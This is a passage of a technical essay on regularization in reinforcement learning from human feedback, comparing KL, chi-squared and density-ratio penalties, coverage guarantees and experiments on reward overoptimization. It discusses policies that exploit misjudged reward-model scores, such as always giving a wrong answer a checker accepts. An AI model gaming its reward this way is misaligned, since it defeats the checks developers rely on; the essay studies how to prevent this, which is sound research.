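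At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy would solve nearly everything in the table. The chi-squared policy would reach 100% only on tasks that the reference policy solves at least 5% of the time. It would reach 21% on the 1% task and 2.1% on the 0.1% task. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β, then calculating β from the reference policy's success rate on a batch of samples. This would help a chi-squared penalty more than a KL penalty, but for the hardest tasks, seeing a few successes would take thousands of samples.

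Improving a graded reward requires less departure from the reference policy. If rewards are normally distributed under that policy, raising the average by two standard deviations takes a KL of 2 nats, a chi-squared of about 12 or a density-ratio cap of about 17. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a more general limit for KL, under which the improvement in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence.

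### The price of pessimism

The guarantee for χPO includes the term β · C(π\*), which accounts for the reward lost by penalizing a good comparator policy. Developers accept this loss even if the reward model is perfect, because they don't know that it is.

The policy that always solves the 0.1% task has a coverage coefficient of 1,000. At β = 0.05, the coverage term (β times this coefficient) is 50, so the guarantee is worthless when rewards run from 0 to 1. Cutting the term to 0.1 requires a β of 0.0001. The remaining overoptimization term, ε²/(2β), is then 0.5 if the reward model's root-mean-square error ε is 0.01, but only 0.005 if ε is 0.001. A more accurate reward model therefore lets developers use a weaker penalty and keep more of the achievable reward.

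### How length multiplies the ratios

The values in the table don't depend on answer length if training changes only the balance between correct and wrong answers. Real training also changes wording, formatting and many other things that don't affect the reward. These changes affect density ratios far more than KL, because density ratios multiply across tokens while KL adds.

If every token in a 500-token response becomes 1.05 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 40 billion times as likely. A policy whose responses all look like this has a KL divergence of about 24 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 40 billion. It would exceed a density-ratio cap of 900 after 140 tokens.

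*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) includes a proof that KL is at most log(1 + chi-squared). A chi-squared limit of 809 therefore allows at most 6.7 nats for the whole response, whatever its length. That averages 0.013 nats per token over 500 tokens, or 0.0007 over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The useful change on the 0.1% task uses 5.9 of the 6.7 nats.

Suppose training makes that useful change and also shifts the wording slightly, with an independent chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each of 500 tokens. The total KL rises from 5.9 to about 8.4 nats, while chi-squared rises from 809 to about 117,000. To keep chi-squared at 809, a developer would have to give up most of the improvement or prevent any change in wording.

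KL penalties also grow with length, but more slowly. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that in a typical reasoning trace, each attempt at a problem contains hundreds of tokens, all penalized, while the decisions between attempts involve far fewer penalized actions. The penalty therefore restrains how the model writes its attempts much more than how it decides what to do next.

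### Estimating chi-squared, and penalizing tokens instead

Long responses also make chi-squared hard to measure, because a few enormous ratios can dominate the average of w. Suppose log w is normally distributed over the policy's samples and the KL is 24 nats. The variance must then be 48, because the average of 1/w is always 1. Half of the average of w comes from responses with log ratios above 72, which occur about twice in a trillion samples. An estimate from a thousand samples would almost certainly be too low by many orders of magnitude.

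Laidlaw and colleagues used a loss of w + 1/w − 2 for each sampled response in their language-model experiment. This loss has the right average, again because 1/w averages 1, and it is smallest when w is 1. They found that it worked well, but rare, huge values of w are still a problem.

Even KL estimates can fail when they involve ratios for whole sequences. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared three estimators. The one containing 1/w had rare, extreme spikes that derailed training. The plain log ratio became strongly negative and training lost stability, while half the squared log ratio stayed stable. The choice of estimator also affects the final reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with β = 0.1, setups with unbiased gradients consistently beat a biased one. Some of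 the reward lost under a KL penalty may therefore be due to how developers implement it.

A natural way around these problems is to calculate a divergence at each token and add up the results. Summing over the whole vocabulary makes each token's divergence exact. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists this as one option for KL, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses it to estimate chi-squared. The calculation takes one pass through each model and doesn't require sampling alternative tokens.

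Constraining the sum of per-token chi-squared divergences is different from constraining the chi-squared divergence of the whole response. The reference policy might fail 99.9% of the time in at least two ways.

- Everything depends on the first token, and the reference policy picks the right one 0.1% of the time. Always picking it gives a per-token total of 999, the same as for the whole response.
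- The answer is right only if all 500 tokens avoid an error, which the reference policy makes 1.4% of the time at each token. Avoiding the error every time gives a per-token total of only about 7, close to the KL of 6.9 nats.

The second case is more like long reasoning, so a per-token penalty penalizes useful improvement there much less. It also penalizes a bad response much less if the policy reaches it through 500 small changes. When change is spread over many tokens, the per-token version loses most of the extra protection that was the reason for choosing chi-squared over KL.

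### When the reference policy rarely succeeds

One objection to tight limits is that they help only when the reference policy is already capable. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model things it could hardly do before, and a policy limited to ten times the reference probabilities can't learn to reliably do what the reference policy does once in a thousand tries.

The objection is right that a tight limit reduces the achievable reward, but loosening it is only worthwhile if it still holds back some bad responses. Suppose developers set each budget just high enough to raise success on the 0.1% task to 90%. This table shows how much of the policy's output on some other prompt could then consist of misjudged responses.

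| Reference probability of the misjudged responses | KL of 5.9 nats | Chi-squared of 809 | Density ratio capped at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 57% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 48% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 1 in a billion | 31% | 0.09% | 0.00009% |

None of these constraints can allow the good answer while blocking a mistake that was equally common under the reference policy. If the mistake was a thousand times rarer than the good answer, the chi-squared budget and the density-ratio cap still block most of it, and the KL budget blocks about half. So even with a weak reference policy, there is a case for the stricter constraints when the reward model's mistakes are much rarer than the skills developers want to teach, but I know of no general reason to expect that they will be.

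Improving the reference policy before training, such as by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, lowers every cost in the first table. The reference can also be reset to the current policy from time to time. With a chi-squared budget of 1 per round, success on the 0.1% task can rise to 3.3%, 21%, 62% and then 100% in four rounds. However, a one-in-a-million mistake on another prompt can rise to 0.1%, 3.3%, 21% and 62% over the same rounds. Resets are much safer if annotators label fresh responses each round, since they would have a good chance of noticing a mistake that makes up 3.3% of the output. With a density-ratio cap of 2 per round, the task takes ten rounds to reach 100%, but the mistake reaches only 0.1% in that time.

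### Training with checkable rewards

Many recipes that use checkable rewards have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert reports that some newer ones instead limit the gap between the model being trained and the copy that generated its samples, which may be slightly out of date. One such method, DPPO, skips tokens for which the two models' probabilities differ too much. It uses the difference between the probabilities rather than their ratio because ratios become erratic for unlikely tokens. These limits keep training stable, but they don't stop the model from moving far from the original reference over many updates.

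Dropping the penalty can also make the policy's answers less varied. Dymetman notes that with a right-or-wrong reward, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the reference policy's correct answers in their original proportions. The second policy is much closer to the reference. On the 0.1% task, its KL divergence from the reference is 6.9 nats, compared with 100 nats for a policy that always gives the same answer, if that answer's reference probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰.

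In theory, a KL penalty with a very small β leads to the more varied policy. Dymetman shows that this can fail when the model can't represent that policy. In a toy example, a sequence of three tokens is valid if the first and last match, but the model chooses each token based only on the one before it. There are nine valid sequences, yet the trained model produces a single sequence 63% of the time at β = 0.2 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

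A weak KL penalty may also fail to prevent collapse when the reward is poor. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards based on the models' own certainty. For most of these rewards, a KL coefficient of 0.005 only delayed the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Developers often sample many responses from a model, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them, which implicitly imposes a chi-squared constraint. Russo proves that the ideal result maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement within a per-token chi-squared budget. The data determine the size of this budget, which is large when the choice of token strongly affects success and tiny when it doesn't. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises its success rate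 from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

### Regularizing gradients

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL penalty with one that doesn't depend on the reference policy. The idea is that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where small changes to a response greatly change its score. The method penalizes the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy reward, which measures how sensitive it is to small changes in the model's weights. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. In one setup, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

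The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with two kinds of reward, a rule-based check and the verdict of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that is given the correct answer.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
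| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's result by eight percentage points and did not help the larger one. It did prevent the larger model from collapsing almost completely with the judge. The gradient penalty did better than either alternative in every row. On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. In runs with the most accurate reward model, though, resetting the reference worked slightly better than the gradient penalty.

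The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits text very well. The paper also warns that the penalty could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. Moya and colleagues make a similar point about checkers, where the gradient measures how sensitive the checker's reward is to the weights, not whether the accepted answers are correct. A policy that always gives a wrong answer the checker accepts already has the maximum reward, so its gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect on it.

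### Penalizing only uncertain responses

Other methods apply a penalty only where the reward model's score is doubtful. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a distribution of plausible rewards and optimize

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

If a response's reward is known to be 0.5, the formula gives 0.5. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and β is 0.1, it gives 0.07. The result is close to the average reward when β is very large and to the worst case when β is very small. The formula therefore covers several earlier ways of combining an ensemble's scores.

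*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty selectively when training image generators. It ranks the images in each batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. Images that rank much higher on the proxy than on the other two count as uncertain, and GARDO applies the penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10%. It also resets the reference policy periodically and gives a bonus to good images that differ from the rest.

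He and colleagues trained one model to render text legibly and another to follow prompts about the number, position and attributes of objects. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that they did not use in training.

| Method | Text: proxy score | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy score | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
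| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO recovered the proxy reward lost under the uniform penalty and avoided most of the damage seen with no penalty. However, the uniform penalty had the better HPSv3 score on both tasks, and on the object task GARDO's score ended below the starting model's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting images, because even the version without the diversity bonus resets its reference. The method also depends on its extra reward models, which can't detect mistakes they share with the proxy.

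The most relevant result for weak reference policies comes from a counting test. He et al. trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the starting model got right 1% of the time. Training with uniform KL penalties raised this to 9% with a coefficient of 0.04 and 27% with a coefficient of 0.01, and training without a penalty raised it to 28%. GARDO reached 38%. Going from 1% to 38% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least 14 from the starting model.

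## What coverage each guarantee requires

Every method so far works better when the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, as Huang and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses. For any algorithm, any reference policy and any attainable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, there is a true reward function and a reward model with this error for which the algorithm falls short of some comparator policy by at least

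¼ · √C · ε,

even though the comparator's coverage coefficient is no higher than C.

A simple case shows where the √C comes from. Suppose two separate sets of responses each have reference probability 1/C, and a reward model gives every response the same score. The responses in one of the sets are better than all other responses by √C · ε, but the scores are the same whichever set that is. The mean squared error is (1/C) · (C · ε²) = ε² in either case. A policy that always picks from the better set has a coverage coefficient of C. Any policy gives at least one of the sets a probability of half or less. If that set is the better one, the policy loses at least half of √C · ε compared with always picking from it. With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, that is a loss of at least 0.05.

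Only a more accurate reward model would help here. The scores don't contain the missing information, so sampling more responses or using a cleverer penalty can't recover it. Since ε typically shrinks like 1/√n with n preference pairs, competing with a comparator whose coverage coefficient is four times as high takes about four times as many pairs. InferenceTimePessimism and χPO match this dependence on coverage, so the remaining differences between theorems are in which policies must be covered, how coverage is measured and what counts as success.

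### Average and worst-case coverage

The lower bound uses the average density ratio, which can be small even when the worst-case ratio is very large. Suppose the comparator matches the reference policy, except that it raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in 100,000. That response has a density ratio of 10,000, but it adds 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 to the average, so C is about 1.1.

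With ε = 0.01, a guarantee of √C · ε limits the shortfall to about 0.01. Replacing C with the worst-case ratio, as in the better of the two guarantees for best-of-N sampling, raises the limit to 1, the largest shortfall possible if rewards run from 0 to 1. This difference matters for language models, which compute softmax policies. Huang and colleagues point out that such policies can have exponentially large worst-case ratios while their average ratio stays small.

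### Online training with a KL penalty

Song and colleagues make the best-known argument that a KL penalty reduces the need for coverage, in a comparison of DPO with online reinforcement learning. "Online" here means that training samples responses from the current policy and scores them with a fixed reward model, without new human labels.

DPO provably needs a limit on the worst-case density ratio of every possible policy. In one counterexample, there are three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. If DPO learns a policy whose implicit rewards for those two are both too low by 0.01, and β = 0.05, their probabilities are e^(−0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.82 times what they should be. The remaining 18% goes to the third response, which has no data. The DPO loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of two recorded responses.

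Online training would sample the third response and subtract an infinite KL penalty for it. If the learned rewards are bounded, the trained policy therefore stays within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The theorem requires a limit on density ratios only for policies within that divergence. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts the same local condition and notes that it is never stricter than the global one.

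If learned rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the theorem's limit on KL divergence is 2/β, or 40 nats. A policy that always gives one response with reference probability q has a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats, so the limit allows this for any response with reference probability above about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. For those responses, the local and global conditions are identical. Even with a limit of 1 nat, a policy could raise a response's probability from one in a billion to 5.9%, a density ratio of 59 million, compared with a billion if it always gave that response. The difference between the two methods is therefore sharp when some responses have zero reference probability, but much smaller for a language model, which gives every response some probability.

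Because a bounded KL still allows large density ratios, Song and colleagues conjecture that KL-penalized training has no meaningful guarantee if the data cover only the comparator policy.

Experiments with Hybrid Preference Optimization support sampling from the current policy. The method adds to DPO a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled samples. On the TL;DR summarization task, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It also cut the larger model's KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. Some of DPO's problems therefore come from applying the KL penalty only to recorded responses.

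### Faster learning for penalized objectives

A KL penalty also speeds up learning when performance is measured as reward minus the penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the shortfall in this penalized objective can shrink like 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n, once the number of samples n is large enough. If the learner can collect new feedback during training, poor coverage adds to the number of samples it needs rather than multiplying it.

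This is because the objective is nearly flat around its maximum. For a single response, the shortfall of a policy π equals β · KL(π ‖ π_β), where π_β is the policy that maximizes the penalized true reward. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between two equally good responses, β is 0.1, and the reward model overrates one response by 0.01. The learned policy then chooses the overrated response 52.5% of the time, and the shortfall is 0.000125. If the reward error were ten times smaller, the shortfall would be a hundred times smaller.

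Earlier offline versions of this result required all-policy coverage. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) weakened this requirement to single-policy coverage by adding explicit pessimism to their algorithm.

1. Fit a reward function to the recorded rewards by least squares.
2. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each response's estimated reward, large enough that the result almost certainly doesn't exceed the true reward.
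3. Use the closed-form KL-penalized policy for these lowered rewards.

The proof shows why lowering the reward estimates helps. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between π_β and the learned policy. When the reward model overrates some responses, moving from π_β towards the learned policy makes them more likely, so the policies in between may concentrate on responses with large errors. When every error is an underestimate, the same move makes the most underrated responses less likely. The average squared error is then highest under π_β itself, so the data need to cover only π_β.

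Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that some multiplicative dependence on coverage is unavoidable for this objective. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for problems small enough to estimate every reward separately. Let K be the number of prompts times the number of possible responses times the worst-case density ratio of π_β. The best achievable shortfall is about

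- K/(βn) if β is above √(K/n),
- √(K/n) if β is below it.

With K = 100 and n = 10,000, the threshold is β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.02, but at any β below 0.1, it is about 0.1, the same as without a penalty. Faster learning therefore requires a fairly strong penalty.

### From the penalized objective to the true reward

A small shortfall in the penalized objective does not guarantee a high true reward, because π_β itself gives up some reward to stay near the reference policy. Since π_β has at least as high a penalized reward as any comparator,

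comparator's true reward − learned policy's true reward ≤ penalized shortfall + β · KL(comparator ‖ π_ref).

More data reduces the first term but not the second. To bring the total down to a small target, developers have to lower β roughly in proportion to the target, which turns the 1/(βn) rate back into 1/√n. Zhao, Ji and colleagues note in their slides that the slower rate is well established for the unpenalized reward, since estimating rewards from n samples already involves an error of about 1/√n. The faster rates are valid, but they describe how quickly a learner finds the best compromise for a given β, not how good that compromise is.

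### Chi-squared without a coverage term

Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that, with chi-squared and other penalties based on strongly convex functions, the learner can reach the 1/n rate by fitting the reward function and maximizing the penalized reward, without pessimism. Their bound contains no coverage term.

The function f(w) behind a penalty is strongly convex if its second derivative never falls below some positive constant. For KL, the second derivative is 1/w, which vanishes as w grows, so the penalty offers less and less resistance to further increases in an already large ratio. For half the chi-squared divergence, the second derivative is always 1. An error in a response's reward can then change its probability only in proportion to its reference probability. It follows that

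penalized shortfall ≤ (mean squared error under π_ref)/β.

In the earlier example, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.05 gives an overrated one-in-a-million response 99.8% of the time. If every response's true reward is 0, that policy's shortfall is 0.69, all of it from the KL penalty. Using half the chi-squared divergence as the penalty instead raises the response's probability only 21-fold, and the shortfall is about 0.00001, within the bound of 0.00002.

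Coverage returns as soon as we ask about true reward. The previous argument works for this penalty too, with a cost of (β/2) · [C(π*) − 1] for a comparator π*. The shortfall in true reward is therefore at most

ε²/β + (β/2) · [C(π*) − 1],

which with the best β equals ε · √(2[C(π*) − 1]). Apart from the constant, this is the lower bound at the start of this section. The theorem has no coverage term because it compares the learned policy only with the best chi-squared-penalized policy, which never strays far from the reference.

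Zhao, Ji and colleagues varied how well the reference policy covered the good actions, both in simulations with linear rewards and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a KL penalty, worse coverage meant a larger shortfall, although on MNIST the gap closed as the data grew. With a chi-squared penalty, the curves for different levels of coverage soon came close together. Each penalty had its own objective, so these results don't show which led to more true reward.

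### Whether a KL penalty supplies its own coverage

Several recent papers argue that the coverage problem largely disappears once the analysis accounts for the KL penalty. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) considers one best option and several that are almost as good. Without a penalty, the best policy always picks the best option, and data from a policy that always picks another option don't cover the best policy at all, however small the difference in reward. With a penalty, no policy that always picks one option can be close to optimal, so the learner can discard all such policies before seeing any data.

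In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also rely on the fact that, for rewards from 0 to 1, no policy that could be optimal exceeds a density ratio of e^(1/β). They conclude that a learner can use its estimated rewards as they are, without pessimism, and still reach the 1/n rate.

In Ji and colleagues' comparison of results, the shortfall for this method is proportional to e^(1/β)/(βn). The exponential factor is only 2.7 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.05. A KL penalty supplies its own coverage in this sense, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful at the small coefficients in current recipes. The task is easier for learners that can gather new feedback, and *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that they can learn fast without any coverage assumption.

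Agents that act over many steps raise a further problem. When actions have predictable effects and the number of steps is fixed, the best KL-penalized policy makes no sequence of events more than e^(H/β) times as likely, where H is the largest possible total reward. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that this limit fails when the effects are random, and proves a weaker one. If some event has probability p under the best penalized policy, its probability under the reference policy is at least

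e^(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β).

For β = 6H, an event with a 1% chance under the best policy has at least a 0.006% chance under the reference policy. For β = H, that guaranteed minimum falls below one in 10¹⁵.

When β is at least 1.4H, this is enough for a pessimistic algorithm to learn from the reference policy's own data without any coverage assumption, using an amount of data polynomial in the desired accuracy. At β = 1.4H, the best policy makes no action in any state more than about twice as likely as it is under the reference policy. In a one-step task with rewards from 0 to 1, the threshold would be β = 1.4, 28 times the typical 0.05. Liu acknowledges that the bounds have large constants and that, at the sample sizes in the simulations, they exceed the loss from returning the reference policy.

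Liu proves that, for small β, a KL penalty without pessimism can fail even when the data cover the best policy well. In the example, an agent makes a single choice. The reference policy picks a main action half the time, and this action succeeds 75% of the time. The other half is spread over many rare actions, each of which succeeds 50% of the time. Many of the rare actions appear exactly once in the data, and about half of these succeeded on that one try, which gives them an estimated success rate of 100%. The KL-penalized policy puts at least half its probability on actions with this inflated estimate, and on average it loses at least about 9% of the largest possible total reward. The pessimistic algorithm's loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

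The failure requires β to be below about 3% of the largest possible total reward. Song and colleagues conjectured this kind of failure for preferences, whereas this result concerns recorded rewards. Together, Liu's results show fairly clearly that in this setting a strong KL penalty provides enough coverage by itself, while a weak one needs another source of pessimism.

Most of these theorems assume that the reference policy generated the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) drops this assumption, but the data must then include every action the reference policy might take in the states that the best penalized policy visits, because the penalized policy gives each of those actions some probability.

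### The guarantees side by side

The table shows how the shortfall shrinks as n grows, up to constants and logarithmic factors, assuming the reward model's mean squared error shrinks like 1/n. Where the objective includes a penalty, β is held fixed.

| Method | Objective | Coverage condition | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (Song and colleagues) | Reward minus KL penalty | Worst-case ratio of every policy | 1/√n |
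| Online training with a KL penalty (Song and colleagues) | Reward minus KL penalty | Worst-case ratio of every policy within a KL limit | 1/√n |
| DPO+SFT | True reward | Comparator only, with a convex-like reward class | 1/√n |
| χPO | True reward | Average ratio of the comparator | 1/√n |
| InferenceTimePessimism | True reward | Average ratio of the comparator | 1/√n |
| Best-of-N with the best N | True reward | Average ratio of the comparator | 1/n^(1/3) |
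| Best-of-N with the best N | True reward | Worst-case ratio of the comparator | 1/√n |
| KL penalty with pessimism (Zhao, Ji and colleagues) | Reward minus KL penalty | Best penalized policy only | 1/n |
| KL penalty without pessimism (Wu and colleagues) | Reward minus KL penalty | Best penalized policy only, with a factor of e^(1/β) | 1/n |
| KL penalty with pessimism over many steps (Liu) | Reward minus KL penalty | None, if β is at least 1.4H | 1/n^(1/(1 + 6H/β)) |
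| Chi-squared penalty without pessimism (Zhao, Ji and colleagues) | Reward minus chi-squared penalty | None | 1/n |

All the 1/n rates are for penalized objectives, so they don't make those methods better than χPO or InferenceTimePessimism at raising true reward.

### Coverage measured by features

Density ratios are computed separately for each response, so they don't account for how reward models generalize across responses. If a rare response combines features that are common in the data, a reward model may score it accurately even if that response wasn't in the data. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used this idea to give a pessimistic algorithm a guarantee that depends on feature coverage when rewards are linear in known features.

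Zhao, Ji and colleagues use a more general measure, D². For a given response, they divide the squared difference between two reward functions that the model could represent by the functions' average squared difference under the reference policy. D² is the largest such ratio over all pairs. If it is small, any two of these functions that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree on this response.

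Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features. Nearly all the data consist of two responses in equal numbers, with features (1, 0) and (½, ½). A third response, with features (0, 1), has a reference probability of one in a million. Its reward must be twice the second response's reward minus the first's. A root-mean-square error of ε on the data therefore allows an error of at most √10 · ε on the third response, and its D² is 10. A policy that always gives the third response has a density ratio of a million. Song and colleagues use three responses with these features to explain how DPO can correctly favour a response that is missing from the data.

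D² also determines how pessimistic Zhao, Ji and colleagues' algorithm is, because the algorithm subtracts an allowance proportional to the square root of D² from each estimated reward. D² is 2 for the two common responses, so the allowance for the rare response is only about 2.2 times as large as for either common one. If the algorithm had to estimate each response's reward separately, the rare response's allowance would be about 700 times as large.

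The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the reward is linear in these features. If the model is flexible enough to misjudge the one-in-a-million response while scoring everything else correctly, D² for that response is a million and the improvement disappears. A trick that involves a feature missing from the data isn't covered either. Feature-based coverage can look worse than density ratios. If a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses with unrelated rewards, the reference policy's coverage coefficient is 1 but its average D² is 1,000, because D² also depends on how many separate rewards the learner has to estimate.

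For neural networks, people can only approximate D² with heuristics. χPO's theorem can't use shared features. Huang and colleagues say their proof technique does not appear able to give guarantees that reflect the structure of the reward class.

### Preferences that no reward can explain

Most of these guarantees assume that each response has a hidden reward that determines how often it is preferred to others. But people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no response is best. A common goal in such cases is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al.) proves that data covering this policy is not enough to find it.

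A small example shows why data that cover a minimax winner may not be enough to learn one. Responses A and B each make up half the data, and each beats the other half the time. C is never in the data. In one world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B. In the other, A and B swap roles. A is a minimax winner in the first world and B is in the second, and the policy that always gives either one has a density ratio of 2. But the data are the same in both worlds, since they contain only comparisons between A and B. Whatever policy the learner chooses, in one of the worlds some response beats it at least 58% of the time. The best the learner can do is give each response a third of the time, which achieves this bound.

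The Bradley–Terry model rules this situation out. If A and B tie, they have the same reward, so C does equally well against both and the learner can safely choose either. When preferences don't come from a hidden reward, the learner also has to know how a policy would fare against challengers that may be missing from the data. In the theorem, too, the winner's worst-case density ratio is at most 2, but with any amount of data, every algorithm returns a policy that some challenger beats at least about 53% of the time, on average, in at least one of two possible worlds.

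Huang and colleagues therefore propose an iterative version of χPO with a weaker guarantee. It first learns from the data how likely any response is to beat any other. In each round, it scores responses by how often they would beat the current policy's responses, then updates the policy under the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

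For any limit on the challenger's chi-squared divergence, the guarantee has two main parts. The first is a statistical error that grows in proportion to the limit and shrinks like 1/√n. The second is how much stronger the best challenger overall is than the best challenger within the limit. The method therefore works well if some challenger that the data cover is nearly as strong as the best one. In the example, response C is outside the data, so more comparisons would never remove the second part. If C made up 5% of the data, a policy that always gave it would have a chi-squared divergence of 19, and with enough comparisons the learner could tell which world it was in.

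Wu and colleagues' guarantee also applies to general preferences and needs only single-policy coverage. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two results define success differently. Wu and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from the challenger's score as well as the policy's, so a challenger that always gives a response outside the data receives an infinite penalty and is excluded from the comparison.

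## Where the coverage assumptions fail in practice

Most of the theorems so far assume that annotators compared responses from the reference policy, that their prompts resembled the ones used in reinforcement learning, and that their choices reflected the true reward. Real training often violates all three.

### Preference data from other models

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a preference dataset built from 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the developers paired a response from Qwen3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and labeled the larger model's response as preferred, without having a person or model judge the individual pairs. They then trained their own model on these pairs with DPO, although it had generated none of the responses.

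With data like these, staying close to π_ref guarantees little about reward error. If μ is the data distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound still holds, but with π/μ in place of π/π_ref:

average error under π ≤ √[(average of π/μ under π) × (mean squared error under μ)].

A policy identical to π_ref has zero divergence from it, but the average of π_ref/μ over its responses may still be large. If π_ref and the data distribution μ differ by a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each token, independently across tokens, the average ratio over 500 tokens is 1.01^500, or about 145. The reward model's average error on π_ref's responses could then be about 12 times (the square root of 145) its root-mean-square error on the data.

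The opposite mismatch, where a response is common in the data but very rare under π_ref, also causes problems. If each token of a 500-token response is 10% less likely under π_ref than under μ, a policy that produces the response as often as it appears in the data has a density ratio above 10²². A chi-squared penalty or a ratio cap rules out such a policy, even when the data cover the response well. χPO failed this way in Barla and colleagues' three-response problem. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization avoids this failure by comparing the policy with the reward model's training data.

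In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, against 17 reward models with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The model began with an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Most reasonably accurate reward models raised this to around 60, about what DPO achieved with the same preference data. Results were much worse when the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from the PPO prompts, even though some of these reward models were among the most accurate on the RewardBench 2 test. Changing the KL coefficient to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

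The same policy also generated 16 responses per prompt for a best-of-N test with 113 reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of this test well (correlation 0.87). So apparently the mismatched reward models could rank the starting policy's responses, and the problems began when PPO changed the policy. Best-of-16 may have been safer because it can't make any response more than 16 times as likely, although Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

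### Shifted prompts and clipped penalties

The bound that Tang and colleagues prove for shifted prompts multiplies the reward error by one factor for prompts and another for responses. The prompt factor is the square root of the average squared ratio between a prompt's probability in policy training and its probability in the labelled data. Suppose coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and half of the prompts in policy training. The factor is then

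√(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99) ≈ 5.0.

The bound on reward error is five times larger even if the policy has not changed. KL penalties, chi-squared penalties and ratio caps cannot reduce this increase because they affect only the response factor. If the labelled data contain no coding questions, the prompt factor is infinite. The response factor is the largest value over all prompts, so a policy that diverges greatly on one kind of prompt has a poor bound overall.

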